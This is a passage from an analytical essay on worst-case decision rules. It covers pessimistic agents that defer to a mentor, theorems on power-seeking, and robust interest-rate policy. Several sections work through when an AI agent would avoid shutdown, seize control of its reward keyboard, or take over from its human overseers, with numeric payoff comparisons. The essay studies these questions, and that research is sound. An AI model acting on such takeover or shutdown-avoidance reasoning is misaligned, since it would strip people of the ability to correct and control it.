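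The case for burning also assumes that the agent has no less destructive way to protect itself. Suppose it could build a shelter, worth 0.5 in the hostile hypothesis and 0.8 in the ordinary one. The shelter does as well as burning in the hostile hypothesis and better in the ordinary one, so the agent would never burn the energy. Even an agent that considered only the minimum would choose the shelter, with a minimum of 0.5 against 0.3. An infra-Bayesian agent would build it once the weight on the ordinary hypothesis fell below about 0.71. It would therefore start protecting itself sooner, but by reducing its exposure instead of removing options.

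It is also not obvious that spare energy makes the worst case worse. Another participant in these discussions interprets Murphy as the tendency of things to run down, usually into a state of little use to anyone. On that interpretation, burning fuel speeds up that decline. The same writer allows exceptions for states that are worse than ruin, such as a minefield left over from a war, where a little random destruction might help.

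### Learning what nature has chosen

In the first reply to the reader, the developer also distinguished two hypotheses about how Murphy controls a coin whose tosses the agent has to predict. Under one, Murphy chooses the coin's bias once, before the first toss. Under the other, he can choose a new bias for every toss.

If the coin's bias is fixed, the agent can use Laplace's rule of succession to estimate the chance of heads as $(k+1)/(n+2)$ after $k$ heads in $n$ tosses. After 80 heads in 100 tosses, this is about 79 per cent. If Murphy picked a coin that lands heads four times in five, the agent will soon be right about four times in five. Murphy does best to pick a fair coin, which makes the agent right half the time. If he can choose again at every toss, the agent can't use past tosses to predict the next one. He also knows the agent's rule, so he can make every guess wrong unless the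 agent has a source of randomness that he can't predict. Kosoy and Appel don't assume that the agent has one.

Learning is therefore a third remedy, alongside control and reducing exposure, but only where the unknown probability is fixed. Suppose the chance of a wet year on the farm is fixed somewhere between 30 and 70 per cent, and is really 60. Maize beats sorghum whenever the chance is above 37.5 per cent. Once the farmer's records rule out anything lower, she switches to maize and averages 68 a year instead of 50. Knowing the true chance also lowers the most she would pay for a well that makes every year wet, from 50 to 32. If the chance could change arbitrarily every year within the same range, her records would not help, however long she kept them. She would keep planting sorghum and would still pay up to 50 for the well.

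So two agents with the same range of uncertainty can differ greatly in how much they seek control. An unmeasured physical constant is like the coin with a fixed bias. A rival who can change his mind is more like the coin with a new bias at every toss, though real rivals usually have habits, and an agent that could learn them would have less to guard against.

The agent also has to weigh evidence properly. Suppose one of its models assigned an observation a probability of 50 per cent, and another assigned it 1 per cent. If the agent updates each model separately and then returns to complete uncertainty about which is right, it discards evidence that favours the first model by fifty to one. A feared outcome that the evidence has nearly ruled out would then count as much as before. Kosoy and Appel instead scale each model by how well it predicted the observation. They also keep a record of what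 the agent would have earned had it observed something else. Without that record, the agent might abandon a plan that looked best at the start.

An agent that is still learning can make mistakes that can't be undone, which researchers call traps. A defender of the theory said it was fairly clear that an agent can learn when there are no traps, for example when time divides into episodes and nothing carries over from one to the next. Burning all the fuel is a trap if the world turns out to be ordinary. The developer suspected that a real infra-Bayesian agent would act normally at first and start burning energy only if things began to go badly. This seems sensible when there is some warning of trouble, but otherwise the agent needs a way to avoid traps it has never seen.

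### A pessimist with a mentor

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, design an idealized agent for that problem. It starts with a list of complete models of the world, each with a probability, and updates the probabilities as it learns. At each step, it adds models to its model set, starting with the most probable, until their total probability exceeds a fixed threshold, $\beta$. It then finds the plan whose lowest expected reward across the set is highest. Raising $\beta$ adds less probable models and makes the agent more pessimistic.

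Before acting, the agent decides whether to let a mentor choose for it. The mentor can be a person or a policy that the agent's designers know to be safe. The agent randomly draws one model of the world and one model of the mentor, according to their probabilities, and calculates how much reward the mentor would earn in that world. It defers to the mentor if that reward exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if its worst-case value is zero.

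In the earlier choice about energy, suppose the ordinary model has probability 0.86 and the hostile model 0.10. A third model, with probability 0.04, matches the ordinary one except that burning the energy, which nobody has done before, ends all reward forever.

| Pessimism $\beta$ | Models in the set | Worst case of burning | Worst case of acting normally | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
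| 0.80 | Ordinary | 0.3 | 1 | Acts normally |
| 0.95 | Ordinary, hostile | 0.3 | 0 | Burns the energy, unless it happens to defer |
| 0.99 | All three | 0 | 0 | Defers to the mentor |

If the agent is sure that its mentor acts normally, and the random margin is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2, then in the middle row it defers about three times in ten and burns the energy the rest of the time. More pessimism therefore makes this agent more destructive at first, then more careful once its set of models includes some in which its own drastic actions turn out badly, as well as some in which the world does.

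Cohen and Hutter prove a general version of the last row. Take any event that has never happened, and imagine a copy of the true model that agrees with it until the event occurs and then gives zero reward for ever. Until the event occurs, the two make identical predictions, so no evidence can change their relative probability. If $\beta$ is high enough, the copy will probably stay in the model set for the agent's whole life. Any plan that causes the event then has a worst case of zero, so the agent either finds a better plan or defers. The probability that the agent ever causes the event for the first time, without the mentor choosing the action, is at most

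$$\frac{1-\beta}{w_E},$$

where $w_E$ is the probability that the agent gave the copy at the start. With a $w_E$ of 0.04, the limit is 25 per cent for a $\beta$ of 0.99 and 2.5 per cent for 0.999. For 0.95 the expression exceeds 1, so it guarantees nothing, which fits the middle row.

The designers don't have to describe the event or even think of it. The agent's models only need to be rich enough to detect it, although an event whose copy starts out very improbable requires more pessimism. The result covers new ways of seizing control as well as new ways of destroying fuel. It also covers new things that would be good, since the agent is wary of anything without precedent. It stops applying to an event once a precedent exists, so it doesn't cover welding gates shut if the mentor has already welded a neighbour's gate shut.

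Cohen and Hutter also consider an agent that might seize control of its own reward, a number that people in an office type at a keyboard. Under one model, the reward is whatever number someone enters, and under another, it is how satisfied the people are. An ordinary Bayesian agent would benefit from taking over the keyboard to find out which model is right. To keep control of the keyboard, it could plausibly need to control all existing infrastructure. A pessimistic agent that takes both models seriously would expect little reward from seizing the keyboard, because doing so would presumably not satisfy anyone.

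Suppose seizing the keyboard is worth 1 under the first model and 0.1 under the second, and leaving it alone is worth 0.6 under both. If the models have probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, an expected-utility agent values seizing the keyboard at 0.73 and seizes it, while the pessimist values seizing it at 0.1 and leaves it alone. Worst-case planning discourages control here because the agent is unsure what control is worth. Adding a third model, in which people soon cut off the reward of an agent that leaves the keyboard alone, would reverse the pessimist's choice, because leaving it alone would then have a worst case near zero. Cohen and Hutter offer the argument only as informal motivation, and think its worrying half should be taken more seriously than its reassuring half.

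### How much depends on the mentor

When every action available to the agent has a worst case of zero, pessimism alone doesn't determine which one it takes. Cohen and Hutter let the agent break ties arbitrarily, so without a mentor it might still burn the energy. Deferring in such a case is a separate rule that the designers add, because it doesn't follow from maximizing the minimum.

The other condition for deferring isn't pessimistic either, because Cohen and Hutter designed the agent to judge its own plans by the worst model in its set but the mentor by a model drawn at random. If it judged both by the worst model, it would have little reason to defer, because it could do whatever it expected the mentor to do. An agent that treated its mentor like the partner in the earlier example, who might help or do harm, could even have reason to get rid of him.

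The theorem limits what the agent does on its own but not what the mentor does when asked, so the mentor has to be trustworthy. Cohen and Hutter get from "the agent won't cause this catastrophe first" to "the catastrophe probably won't happen" by assuming that the mentor won't cause it. This assumption is weaker than assuming the mentor will recognize danger, since a person may avoid a disaster only because causing it would take a complicated series of actions that nobody would stumble on. But it gives no protection from a careless or malicious mentor.

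The design makes several other assumptions that keep anyone from building it. The agent's list must include the true model of the world and the true model of the mentor. Infra-Bayesianism was developed because a real agent can't count on having the true model of the world on its list. A broad enough list would make the assumption harmless, but then nobody could carry out the calculations. Cohen and Hutter hope that workable approximations would keep some of the benefits. They also cite a 2003 experiment in which Chris Gaskett found that extreme pessimism did more harm than good, though his learner planned for the worst possible outcome instead of the worst plausible model.

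Cohen and Hutter prove that, despite its caution, the agent eventually performs at least as well as its mentor. In one example, the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between an action worth 1 and an action worth 0.5, and the agent outperforms it by learning to take the first action more than half the time. Cohen and Hutter expect a 99 per cent pessimistic agent to outperform a human mentor at many tasks, because people often miss patterns that their own observations make 99 per cent certain.

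As the agent improves, the probability that it defers to the mentor falls towards zero. People therefore have the most influence early on, when the mentor's choices also set the precedents. Letting the mentor act for a period at the start also strengthens the guarantee, because it raises the probability the agent assigns to the true model and, in proportion, to every copy of that model in which a new event ends in disaster.

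## What the theorems on power-seeking imply for worst-case agents

For the agents discussed so far, whether control was worthwhile depended on their particular payoffs. A more general argument is meant to avoid this dependence. Money, energy and staying alive help with almost any aim, so an intelligent agent will probably pursue them whatever it ultimately wants. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called such aims convergent instrumental values in 2012, and people who worry about advanced AI often add power to the list. If they are right, most agents have some reason to seek control, and planning for the worst could strengthen or weaken that reason.

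### Power as achievable value

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define the power of a position as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many goals it might have. Their agent moves between a finite number of states, and a goal is a reward function $R$ that gives each state a reward. The power of state $s$ is

$$\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,E_R\left[V^*_R(s)-R(s)\right].$$

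Here $V^*_R(s)$ is the largest total reward the agent can expect from $s$, when each step counts $\gamma$ times as much as the one before. Subtracting $R(s)$ leaves out the reward for the present state, which the agent can no longer affect. The fraction in front keeps power finite for an agent that cares about the distant future almost as much as the present. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, a dead end has a power of 1/2. A state where the agent can either stay or move for good to a second state has a power of 2/3, which is the average of the larger of two such numbers.

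The average depends on which goals go into it. If the only goal considered is to be switched off, the agent has most power when it is off. Turner and colleagues therefore also count goals. They take any reward function and every other one made by rearranging its rewards among the states. Suppose the futures open to the agent after going right include a relabelled copy of those open after going left. For every version of the reward function that makes left better, swapping the rewards of matching states gives a version that makes right better. Going right is therefore best for at least as many versions as going left.

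In Pac-Man, a player caught by a ghost stays in one final state, while a player who survives can reach thousands of others. Most goals therefore favour avoiding the ghost, even though most are unrelated to the game's score. By the same reasoning, an agent that maximizes its long-run average reward will tend to avoid shutdown if shutdown is a state it can never leave.

### Who selects among the options

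In these theorems, the agent chooses which of its possible futures comes about. Suppose instead that one action always leads to A, while the other leads to B, C or D and the agent can't choose which. The four outcomes are worth 0, 1, 2 and 3 in some order, and each of the 24 possible orders represents a different goal.

| What settles whether B, C or D occurs | The second action is better if | Number of goals that favour it |
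|---|---|---|
| The agent's choice | A is worth less than 3 | 18 of 24 |
| An even lottery | A is worth 0 or 1 | 12 of 24 |
| Nature's choice, for an agent that plans for the worst | A is worth 0 | 6 of 24 |

Having more possible outcomes counts in favour of an action if the agent chooses among them, and against it if nature does. If the second action led to 99 outcomes instead of three, 99 per cent of goals would favour it when the agent chose the outcome, and 1 per cent when nature did. The measure of power changes in the same way. If nature chose which of two states the agent ended up in, the average guaranteed reward would be 1/3, which is worse than the dead end's 1/2.

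So if A is shutdown and nature controls everything that might happen otherwise, a worst-case agent would accept shutdown for three quarters of these goals. It would also gain more than an expected-utility agent by taking over the selection. Averaged over the 24 goals, the second action is worth 2.75 if the agent selects the outcome, 1.5 if a lottery does and 0.25 if nature does. An expected-utility agent that faces the lottery would therefore gain 1.25 by making the selection itself, and a worst-case agent that faces nature would gain 2.5. If both agents can take A as a fallback, these gains drop to about 0.83 and 1.25, which again narrows the gap.

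Most real moves give more options to both the agent and nature. Suppose the second action lets the agent choose between two rooms, each with two possible outcomes, and nature then chooses the outcome within that room. With five outcomes in all, a worst-case agent prefers this action to A for 56 of 120 goals, or 47 per cent. Adding a third room of the same kind raises the share to 54 per cent. Whether a worst-case agent tends to prefer actions with more possible outcomes therefore depends on how quickly its own choices multiply compared with nature's.

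### Retargetability and the maxmin rule

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) shows that the counting argument also works for agents that don't choose optimally, as long as changing their goal can redirect their choices, a property the paper calls retargetability. A decision rule is retargetable from a smaller set of outcomes to a larger one if there are $n$ ways of relabelling the outcomes that each turn any goal leading to the smaller set into one leading to the larger set. The new goal must be among those under consideration, and no two relabellings may produce the same new goal. For any goal, at least $n$ times as many of its versions then lead to the larger set as to the smaller.

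Turner and Tadepalli prove this tendency for seven rules. One is satisficing, in which the agent picks at random among options that are good enough. Another is deliberately choosing the worst option. In the four-outcome example, an agent that chooses the worst option ends up with B, C or D for 18 of 24 goals, the same number as an optimal agent, because it still chooses the outcome itself.

Maxmin is not one of the seven. It also falls outside the broader result for any rule that depends only on the options' expected utilities, because that result gives each option a single probability distribution, while maxmin gives each option a model set. However, the underlying theorem doesn't require expected utilities, so maxmin can be checked directly against the theorem's conditions.

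If the agent selects among B, C and D, each option has a certain result, so taking the minimum changes nothing and maxmin is retargetable towards the larger set, with $n=3$. If nature selects, the theorem's conditions fail, because a relabelling would have to turn each of the 18 goals that favour A into a different goal that favours the second action, and there are only six of those. The conditions do hold in the opposite direction. A is worth 0 in all six goals that favour the second action, so swapping its value with that of B, C or D makes A the better choice. The theorem then implies that at least three times as many goals favour the certain outcome, A, as favour the second action. The actual counts are 18 and 6.

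The original result, that most goals favour keeping more options, holds again if the extra options belong to the agent and each has the same uncertainty as the option it copies. Relabelling the outcomes in both the goal and the model set leaves an action's worst-case value unchanged, so the counting argument still works. A worst-case agent therefore has the usual reason to avoid shutdown if survival only gives it more choices, but it may not if survival also exposes it to dangers it can't limit.

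### Leaving less to chance

Expected-utility agents also have some bias against letting something else decide. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow studied which aims are useful to an agent when little is known about its goals or designers. According to *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024), Gallow found only three: keeping options open, keeping one's current goals, and leaving less of the future to chance.

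A small case shows how the last of these can arise. Suppose the agent can choose A for certain, B for certain, or an even lottery between C and D, with the same four values as before. For an expected-utility agent, A alone is best for 8 goals, B alone for 8 and the lottery alone for 4. For the other 4, the lottery ties with A or B. If nature picks between C and D, a worst-case agent prefers the certain outcome for all four of the tied goals, so A and B are each best for 10 goals.

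The bias is slightly stronger for the worst-case agent, but it isn't specifically towards control. The agent leaves less to chance by taking A, as the farmer did by planting sorghum. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, reports Gallow's point that removing other people could close off some options, since there would be fewer agents to interact with.

### When power can be ranked

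Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, compares positions by the lotteries over outcomes an agent could bring about from them. He assumes an expected-utility agent whose goal is random in a way that treats all outcomes alike. If one position offers every lottery a second does and more, the agent is more likely to choose the first. If the first also extends the second's range of lotteries in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it.

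Gallow objected that a similar definition makes the usefulness of power true by definition, and so uninteresting. Tarsney grants that his first results are elementary but thinks they still matter, because an agent that benefits from a more powerful position may make sacrifices or take risks to reach it. The more serious limitation is that most real choices open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that, without more information about such an agent's goals, no complete ranking of positions can predict which one it is more likely to choose.

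His proof compares two kinds of power over four outcomes. The agent can either rule out one outcome and face an even lottery over the other three, or raise one outcome's chance to 1/2 and leave the others with 1/6 each. If three outcomes are worth 1 and one is worth 0, ruling out the bad one earns 1 on average and boosting a good one earns 5/6. If one is worth 1 and three are worth 0, ruling out a bad one earns 1/3 and boosting the good one earns 1/2. The better choice therefore depends on the goal. This is still true if the agent plans for the worst and assumes that nature will set all the odds it leaves open against it. Ruling out a bad outcome then earns 1 under the first goal and 0 under the second, while boosting a good one earns 1/2 under both, so the agent makes the same choices and the differences are larger.

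Tarsney's results are more informative about agents that could get nearly absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. That power would tempt most expected-utility agents unless they already had good prospects or getting it required a very large sacrifice. It would also tempt a worst-case agent, because the worst case for an agent that can choose any outcome is the outcome it chooses. But a worst-case agent would have to be sure of getting that power, which it rarely could be in a world of many strong rivals.

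An agent can also seek power without taking it from others. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza, each willing to accept whatever toppings anyone else suggests. Each therefore has absolute power over the pizza without anyone else losing any. He thinks power becomes at least partly rivalrous when people want different things and won't defer, but leaves open exactly when an agent would benefit from disempowering others.

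Planning for the worst probably matters most here, because each friend's power depends on how the others are actually disposed to act. A worst-case agent that can't rule out a refusal would guard against it, as it would against the painful action in the earlier game. It could therefore see a conflict over power with friends who would have given it whatever it asked for.

### What the theorems leave out

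Thorstad mainly objects that the theorems support a weaker claim than the one that alarms people. An agent may find power useful without wanting enough of it to disempower humanity. Thorstad says that money would help with many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. He adds that the theorems assume agents are clever enough to overpower humanity, yet model them with simple forms of learning that leave little room for moral understanding. The theorems also leave out designers, who choose goals with some care.

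The later paper goes further and challenges the counting itself. Thorstad replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states where the agent can do things like count sheep but can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem now favours entering it. If agents really would enter, designers have an easy way to make them harmless. But if a sophisticated agent would see that Dreamland is much the same as shutdown, the number of states is not a good guide to its behaviour.

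He also argues that an agent acts on the goal it has, so swapped versions of that goal are irrelevant unless training could easily have produced them. For example, someone who values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100 doesn't have those values in that order merely by luck. As evidence that AI systems can understand such distinctions, he reports that the language model GPT-4o refused to consider giving people tumours to speed up cancer research. A refusal in conversation is weak evidence of how a system would act, but his point about counting swapped goals doesn't depend on it.

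Defenders had anticipated some of these objections. Turner and colleagues accept that designers try to specify good rewards, but think it may be hard to find ones that don't encourage harmful power-seeking. They also say they don't yet understand when seeking power leads an agent to disempower others. Turner and Tadepalli shift the argument from goals to training. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, the early learning algorithm DQN couldn't leave the first room, so changing its reward couldn't redirect it to other rooms. Algorithms that explore better can be redirected, and Turner and Tadepalli expect more capable training methods to be generally easier to redirect. In reply to demands for precise probabilities, Tarsney says that even a 50 per cent chance of a power-seeking superintelligence would be more than enough to worry about.

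These replies give some reason to take the tendency seriously, but Thorstad still seems right that a count of relabelled goals is not a forecast. The earlier finding that a worst-case agent will give up at least as much for reliable control as an expected-utility agent is better supported, because it holds for any goal and so doesn't depend on the count.

### Removing human control on expected value alone

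An agent doesn't have to plan for the worst to benefit from taking over. Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, models an AI system that earns a reward $r$ at every step until people shut it down, which happens with chance $p$ per step. It can instead take control at once and for good, at a cost $C$. Takeover always succeeds, but the system earns nothing during the step it takes. The two policies are worth

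$$V_{\text{stay}}=\frac{r}{1-\gamma(1-p)},\qquad V_{\text{take}}=-C+\frac{\gamma r}{1-\gamma}.$$

With $r=1$, $\gamma=0.99$ and a 1 per cent chance of shutdown, staying under human control is worth about 50 and taking over is worth $99-C$, where $C$ is what the agent loses by taking over. An expected-utility agent would therefore take over if $C$ were below about 49. The agent must be fairly patient, because even with $C=0$ takeover is worthwhile only if $\gamma$ is above about 0.91. Its goal must also not count harm to people. Saklakov represents an aligned system as one with an enormous $C$, which therefore never takes over.

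A worst-case version would replace the known chances with ranges. Suppose the agent knows only that the chance of shutdown is at most 2 per cent per step, so staying guarantees it about 34. Suppose also that a failed takeover leads to immediate shutdown. The expected-utility agent still estimates the chance of shutdown at 1 per cent per step, and it uses the midpoint of any range for the chance that a takeover succeeds.

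| Takeover | Expected-utility agent | Worst-case agent |
|---|---|---|
| Certain to succeed, costs 10 | Takes over (89 against 50) | Takes over (89 against 34) |
| Certain to succeed, costs 60 | Stays (50 against 39) | Takes over (39 against 34) |
| Chance of success between 0.4 and 0.9, costs 10 | Takes over (54 against 50) | Stays (34 against 30) |

A worst-case agent is more willing to take over when it is unsure what people will do, but less willing when it is unsure whether a takeover would succeed. Saklakov assumes that success is certain, so adding worst-case planning to his model without changing that assumption would make the agent look more dangerous than it might be.

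The model also assumes that people can only make things worse for the agent. If their help were expected to double the agent's reward at each step, the expected-utility agent would value staying at about 100 and would refuse to take over even if it gave up no reward by doing so. A worst-case agent that couldn't count on any help would still value staying at 34 and would give up as much as 65 in reward to take over. Saklakov argues that people who foresee such an incentive will try to shut the system down first, so peace is stable only if the system would lose by taking over.

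In the model, the agent also has no way to make shutdown matter less. Suppose another system could carry on its work after a shutdown and earn 80 per cent as much reward, which the agent values as its own. The most the agent would give up for a takeover that was sure to succeed then falls from about 49 to 9 if it maximises expected utility, and from about 65 to 12 if it plans for the worst case. Planning for the worst case therefore raises the most it would give up by only about 3, instead of about 17.

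## Robust control models of policy: stronger or weaker intervention

Saklakov's system either takes over or stays under human control, whereas a central bank already controls an interest rate and has to decide how far to move it when inflation is off target. Around 2000, several economists asked whether a bank that distrusts its model of the economy should move the rate by more or by less. Their models can be solved exactly or by computer, so they can be used to check whether planning for the worst case makes an agent intervene more strongly.

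### Brainard's case for caution

William Brainard gave the best-known answer in 1967, for a policymaker who can attach a probability to everything. Barlevy, in *Policymaking under uncertainty*, sets out a simple version. The policymaker wants some quantity $y$, such as inflation measured from its target, to be zero, and

$$y = x-(k+\varepsilon_k)\,r+\varepsilon_u.$$

Here $x$ is a disturbance that the policymaker can see coming, $r$ is how far the policymaker moves the instrument, and $k$ is the average effect of moving it by one unit. The error in that effect is $\varepsilon_k$, and $\varepsilon_u$ covers all other surprises. Both average zero and are independent of each other. If the loss is $y^2$, its expected value is

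$$(x-kr)^2+\sigma_k^2r^2+\sigma_u^2,$$

where $\sigma_k^2$ and $\sigma_u^2$ are the variances of the two errors. The middle term grows with $r$, because moving a poorly understood instrument adds noise of its own. The best choice is therefore

$$r=\frac{x}{k+\sigma_k^2/k}.$$

With $k=1$ and a standard deviation of 0.5 in the instrument's effect, the policymaker should offset 80 per cent of the disturbance. Uncertainty about $\varepsilon_u$, however large, doesn't change the best choice of $r$, because $r$ has no effect on $\varepsilon_u$. Brainard was careful to limit his conclusion to some kinds of uncertainty, but according to Barlevy, people have sometimes cited it as a general rule.

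Barlevy then replaces the probabilities with a range and has the policymaker plan for the worst. If the instrument's effect is known to lie between two positive numbers, the policymaker should divide $x$ by the midpoint of the range. For a range from 0.5 to 1.5, this means offsetting the whole disturbance, as if there were no uncertainty. Brainard's policymaker would offset only 92 per cent if every value in that range were equally likely, so in this case planning for the worst leads to stronger intervention.

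The worst-case policy changes abruptly if the instrument might work backwards. If the instrument's effect could range from 0.01 to 1.99, the policymaker fully offsets the shock, but if it could range from −0.01 to 2.01, the policymaker does nothing. In the first range, acting reduces the worst possible loss by only about 2 per cent, although it would do far better than that at most values in the range. Barlevy sees this as a weakness of the method, since a small change in one remote possibility can reverse the policy.

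### A pond with an unpredictable inflow

Brainard's policymaker can move the instrument for free. Suppose instead that a farmer tries to keep a pond at a certain mark and that pumping is costly. Let $x$ be the height of the water above the mark, $u$ the water she pumps in (negative if she pumps it out) and $w$ an unexpected inflow. The next day's level is

$$x'=x+u+w,$$

and each day costs her $x^2+u^2$. Her main model says that $w$ is zero. She plans against a nature that chooses $w$ each day and pays $\theta w^2$ for it, where $\theta$ is the penalty parameter.

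Her total cost from now on, less whatever nature pays, has the form $px^2$ for some number $p$, which must satisfy

$$px^2=\min_u\max_w\left\{x^2+u^2-\theta w^2+p(x+u+w)^2\right\}.$$

Write $y=x+u$ for the level she would leave if there were no inflow. Nature's best push is $w=py/(\theta-p)$, which raises the future cost from $py^2$ to $p\theta y^2/(\theta-p)$. The farmer's best reply is to pump $u=-Fx$, where $F=p-1$. Substituting this back into the equation gives

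$$F(1+F)=\frac{\theta}{\theta-1}.$$

| Penalty parameter $\theta$ | Response $F$ | Nature's push, as a share of $x$ | Extra cost if no push ever comes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite | 0.618 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.667 | 0.07 | 0.4% |
| 4 | 0.758 | 0.19 | 3% |
| 3 | 0.823 | 0.27 | 7% |
| Close to 2 | Close to 1 | Close to 0.5 | Close to 24% |

The farmer pumps harder as the penalty on nature's pushes, $\theta$, gets smaller. As $\theta$ falls to 2, she comes close to cancelling the whole error every day. At 2, where $p$ is also 2, the problem breaks down, as the single-step problem did when the penalty was too low. She pumps harder because nature's push is proportional to $y$, the part of the error that she leaves uncorrected, so keeping the pond close to its mark keeps the push small.

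An expected-utility farmer who thinks inflows are random and average zero would respond at 0.618 however large they were. A random inflow is as likely to bring the pond back to its mark as to push it further away, and pumping harder doesn't change the average damage from inflows. The difference between 0.618 and 0.758 is therefore entirely due to the decision rule, and is the clearest case of planning for the worst making an agent intervene more.

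### A pump of unknown strength

Now suppose that nothing flows in, but the farmer isn't sure what her pump does. She has a single day to correct the level, and her cost is

$$(x+bu)^2+u^2,$$

where $b$ is how far one unit of pumping moves the water. If she knows that $b$ is 1, her best response is 0.5 per unit of $x$. If $b$ could be anything from 0.5 to 1.5, nature picks the weakest pump, 0.5, against any response below 1. The best response to a pump of known strength is $b/(1+b^2)$, so she pumps 0.4. If $b$ may have either sign, any pumping could make the level worse, and she leaves the pump off.

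| What the farmer knows about $b$ | Expected-utility response | Worst-case response |
|---|---|---|
| It is 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Between 0.5 and 1.5 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Between −0.5 and 2.5 | 0.36 | 0 |

The expected-utility farmer treats every value in the range as equally likely. She also holds back, for Brainard's reason, but by less.

In these two examples, the farmer intervenes harder when nature acts on the world and more gently when it acts on her instrument. This pattern is a useful guide, but it doesn't always hold. Suppose she has a stronger pump and knows that $b$ is 2, so her best response is 0.4. If she instead knows only that $b$ is between 1 and 3, planning for the worst makes her pump 0.5, while an expected-utility farmer would pump 0.375. A pump of strength 1 is still well worth running, but it has to run harder than a pump of strength 2. A pump of strength 0.5 is hardly worth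 its fuel, so she runs it less. Doubt about an instrument can therefore push the two kinds of agent in opposite directions, and the worst-case agent's direction depends on whether extra force would still be worthwhile in its worst case.

### Rules for setting interest rates

Studies of monetary policy mostly compare simple rules for setting an interest rate. Under the rule John Taylor proposed in 1993, the central bank raises the rate by 1.5 percentage points for each point of inflation above target and by 0.5 points for each point of the output gap, the percentage by which output exceeds what the economy can sustain. Larger numbers mean a more forceful policy.

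*Robust Monetary Policy Under Model Uncertainty in a Small Model* (Onatski and Stock, 2002) and *Modeling Model Uncertainty* (Onatski and Williams, 2003) both start from a two-equation model that Glenn Rudebusch and Lars Svensson estimated for the United States. In it, inflation and output depend on their own past values and on past interest rates. *Does Model Uncertainty Justify Caution?* (Giannoni, 2002) uses a model in which households and firms also look ahead.

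| Study | What the central bank doubts | Response to inflation | Response to output gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Onatski and Stock | Nothing | 2.71 | 1.58 |
| | Shocks and model together, squared losses | 6.42 | 2.75 |
| | Shocks and model together, largest miss only | 4.80 | 3.33 |
| | The model's coefficients, which may change over time | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| Giannoni | Nothing | 2.22 | 0.5 (fixed) |
| | Two slopes, each within a range | 8.29 | 0.5 (fixed) |
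| Onatski and Williams | Nothing | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| | Coefficients, shocks and data | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| | The same, over business cycles only | 1.5 | 0.5 |

The rules differ partly because the studies define losses differently. For example, Onatski and Stock penalize changes in the interest rate, while Onatski and Williams penalize its distance from its normal level. The useful comparisons are therefore between rules within the same study.

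Under Onatski and Stock's broadest form of doubt, nature can choose almost any combination of shocks and modelling errors, and the response to inflation more than doubles. This resembles the pond when $\theta$ is close to its limit, and nature could do all the damage through shocks alone. The rules become less forceful as Onatski and Stock restrict nature to modelling errors and give those errors more structure. When the errors are fixed over time, the response to inflation falls below its level when there is no doubt about the model as the errors grow, while the response to output stays about the same.

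They attribute the forceful rules to the worst case for a central bank, an economy that is unstable on its own and hardly responds to interest rates. The bank then has to move rates a lot to have enough effect, as with the farmer's pump that might have a strength of 1 instead of 2. But Onatski and Stock prove that in a simplified model where the bank doubts only how strongly output affects inflation, the ordinary rules already withstand errors as large as any rule could, so using more force gives no extra protection.

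Giannoni finds the largest increase in the table, from 2.22 to 8.29. The bank doesn't know how strongly spending responds to interest rates or how strongly prices respond to output, so it considers the values within the 95 per cent confidence interval for each. The worst-case values are those that make outside shocks affect inflation and output most. These values also make the interest rate more powerful, but the bank dislikes large swings in the rate and never cancels the shocks completely. On balance, it is worse off and responds more.

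Under the forceful rule, the bank responds to inflation nearly four times as strongly, but if its best estimates are right, the standard deviation of its interest rate is only about a fifth larger. Inflation is steadier under that rule, so the bank has less to respond to. The rule raises the bank's loss by 8 per cent if the estimates are right and lowers it by about 8 per cent in the worst case.

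*Robust Optimal Policy in a Forward-Looking Model with Parameter and Shock Uncertainty* (Giannoni, 2006) allows more flexible rules and several kinds of shock. With reasonable parameter values, the robust rule is again more forceful, but this depends on how the shocks enter the economy and how uncertain the bank is about which kind of supply shock it faces. In his review of the field, Giannoni sees no clear answer to whether robust rules are generally more or less forceful, even among studies that use worst-case planning. One of these studies finds that the bank should respond more to output and less to inflation.

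He also cites Ulf Söderström's 2002 finding that a central bank should respond more forcefully when it is unsure how persistent inflation is. Söderström's policymaker minimizes expected loss and does not plan for the worst case, so the stronger response comes from the uncertainty about persistence.

### What happens when the doubt is measured

Onatski and Williams argue that economists should estimate how uncertain a model is before designing a rule to withstand that uncertainty. They consider three sources of uncertainty: the model's coefficients and time lags, how shocks persist, and errors in the first published figures for inflation and output. They use past data to estimate how large each could be, after ruling out most of the cases in which the economy would be unstable under Taylor's rule.

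With all three sources of uncertainty together, planning for the worst gives responses of 2.0 and 1.0, slightly weaker than the 2.1 and 1.2 without uncertainty. Minimizing the expected loss gives 2.75 and 1.25, so on these estimates the bank intervenes less when it plans for the worst. The comparison isn't quite exact, because the worst-case calculation ignores how errors in different parts of the model are related, and the expected-loss calculation caps disastrous losses. If the bank starts with no firm beliefs about stability, minimizing the expected loss gives much weaker responses of 1.75 and 0.25, and planning for the worst gives no useful answer, because every simple rule that Onatski and Williams tried could then lead to instability.

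Onatski and Williams argue that robust rules are forceful largely because they guard against very slow movements in the economy, such as inflation that builds for many years. A forceful rule limits those movements but makes ordinary business cycles worse. Because the US model describes short-run fluctuations, Onatski and Williams doubt that it is very informative about such slow changes. When they count only uncertainty about cycles lasting between 6 and 32 quarters, the worst-case rule has responses of 1.5 and 0.5, the same values Taylor proposed.

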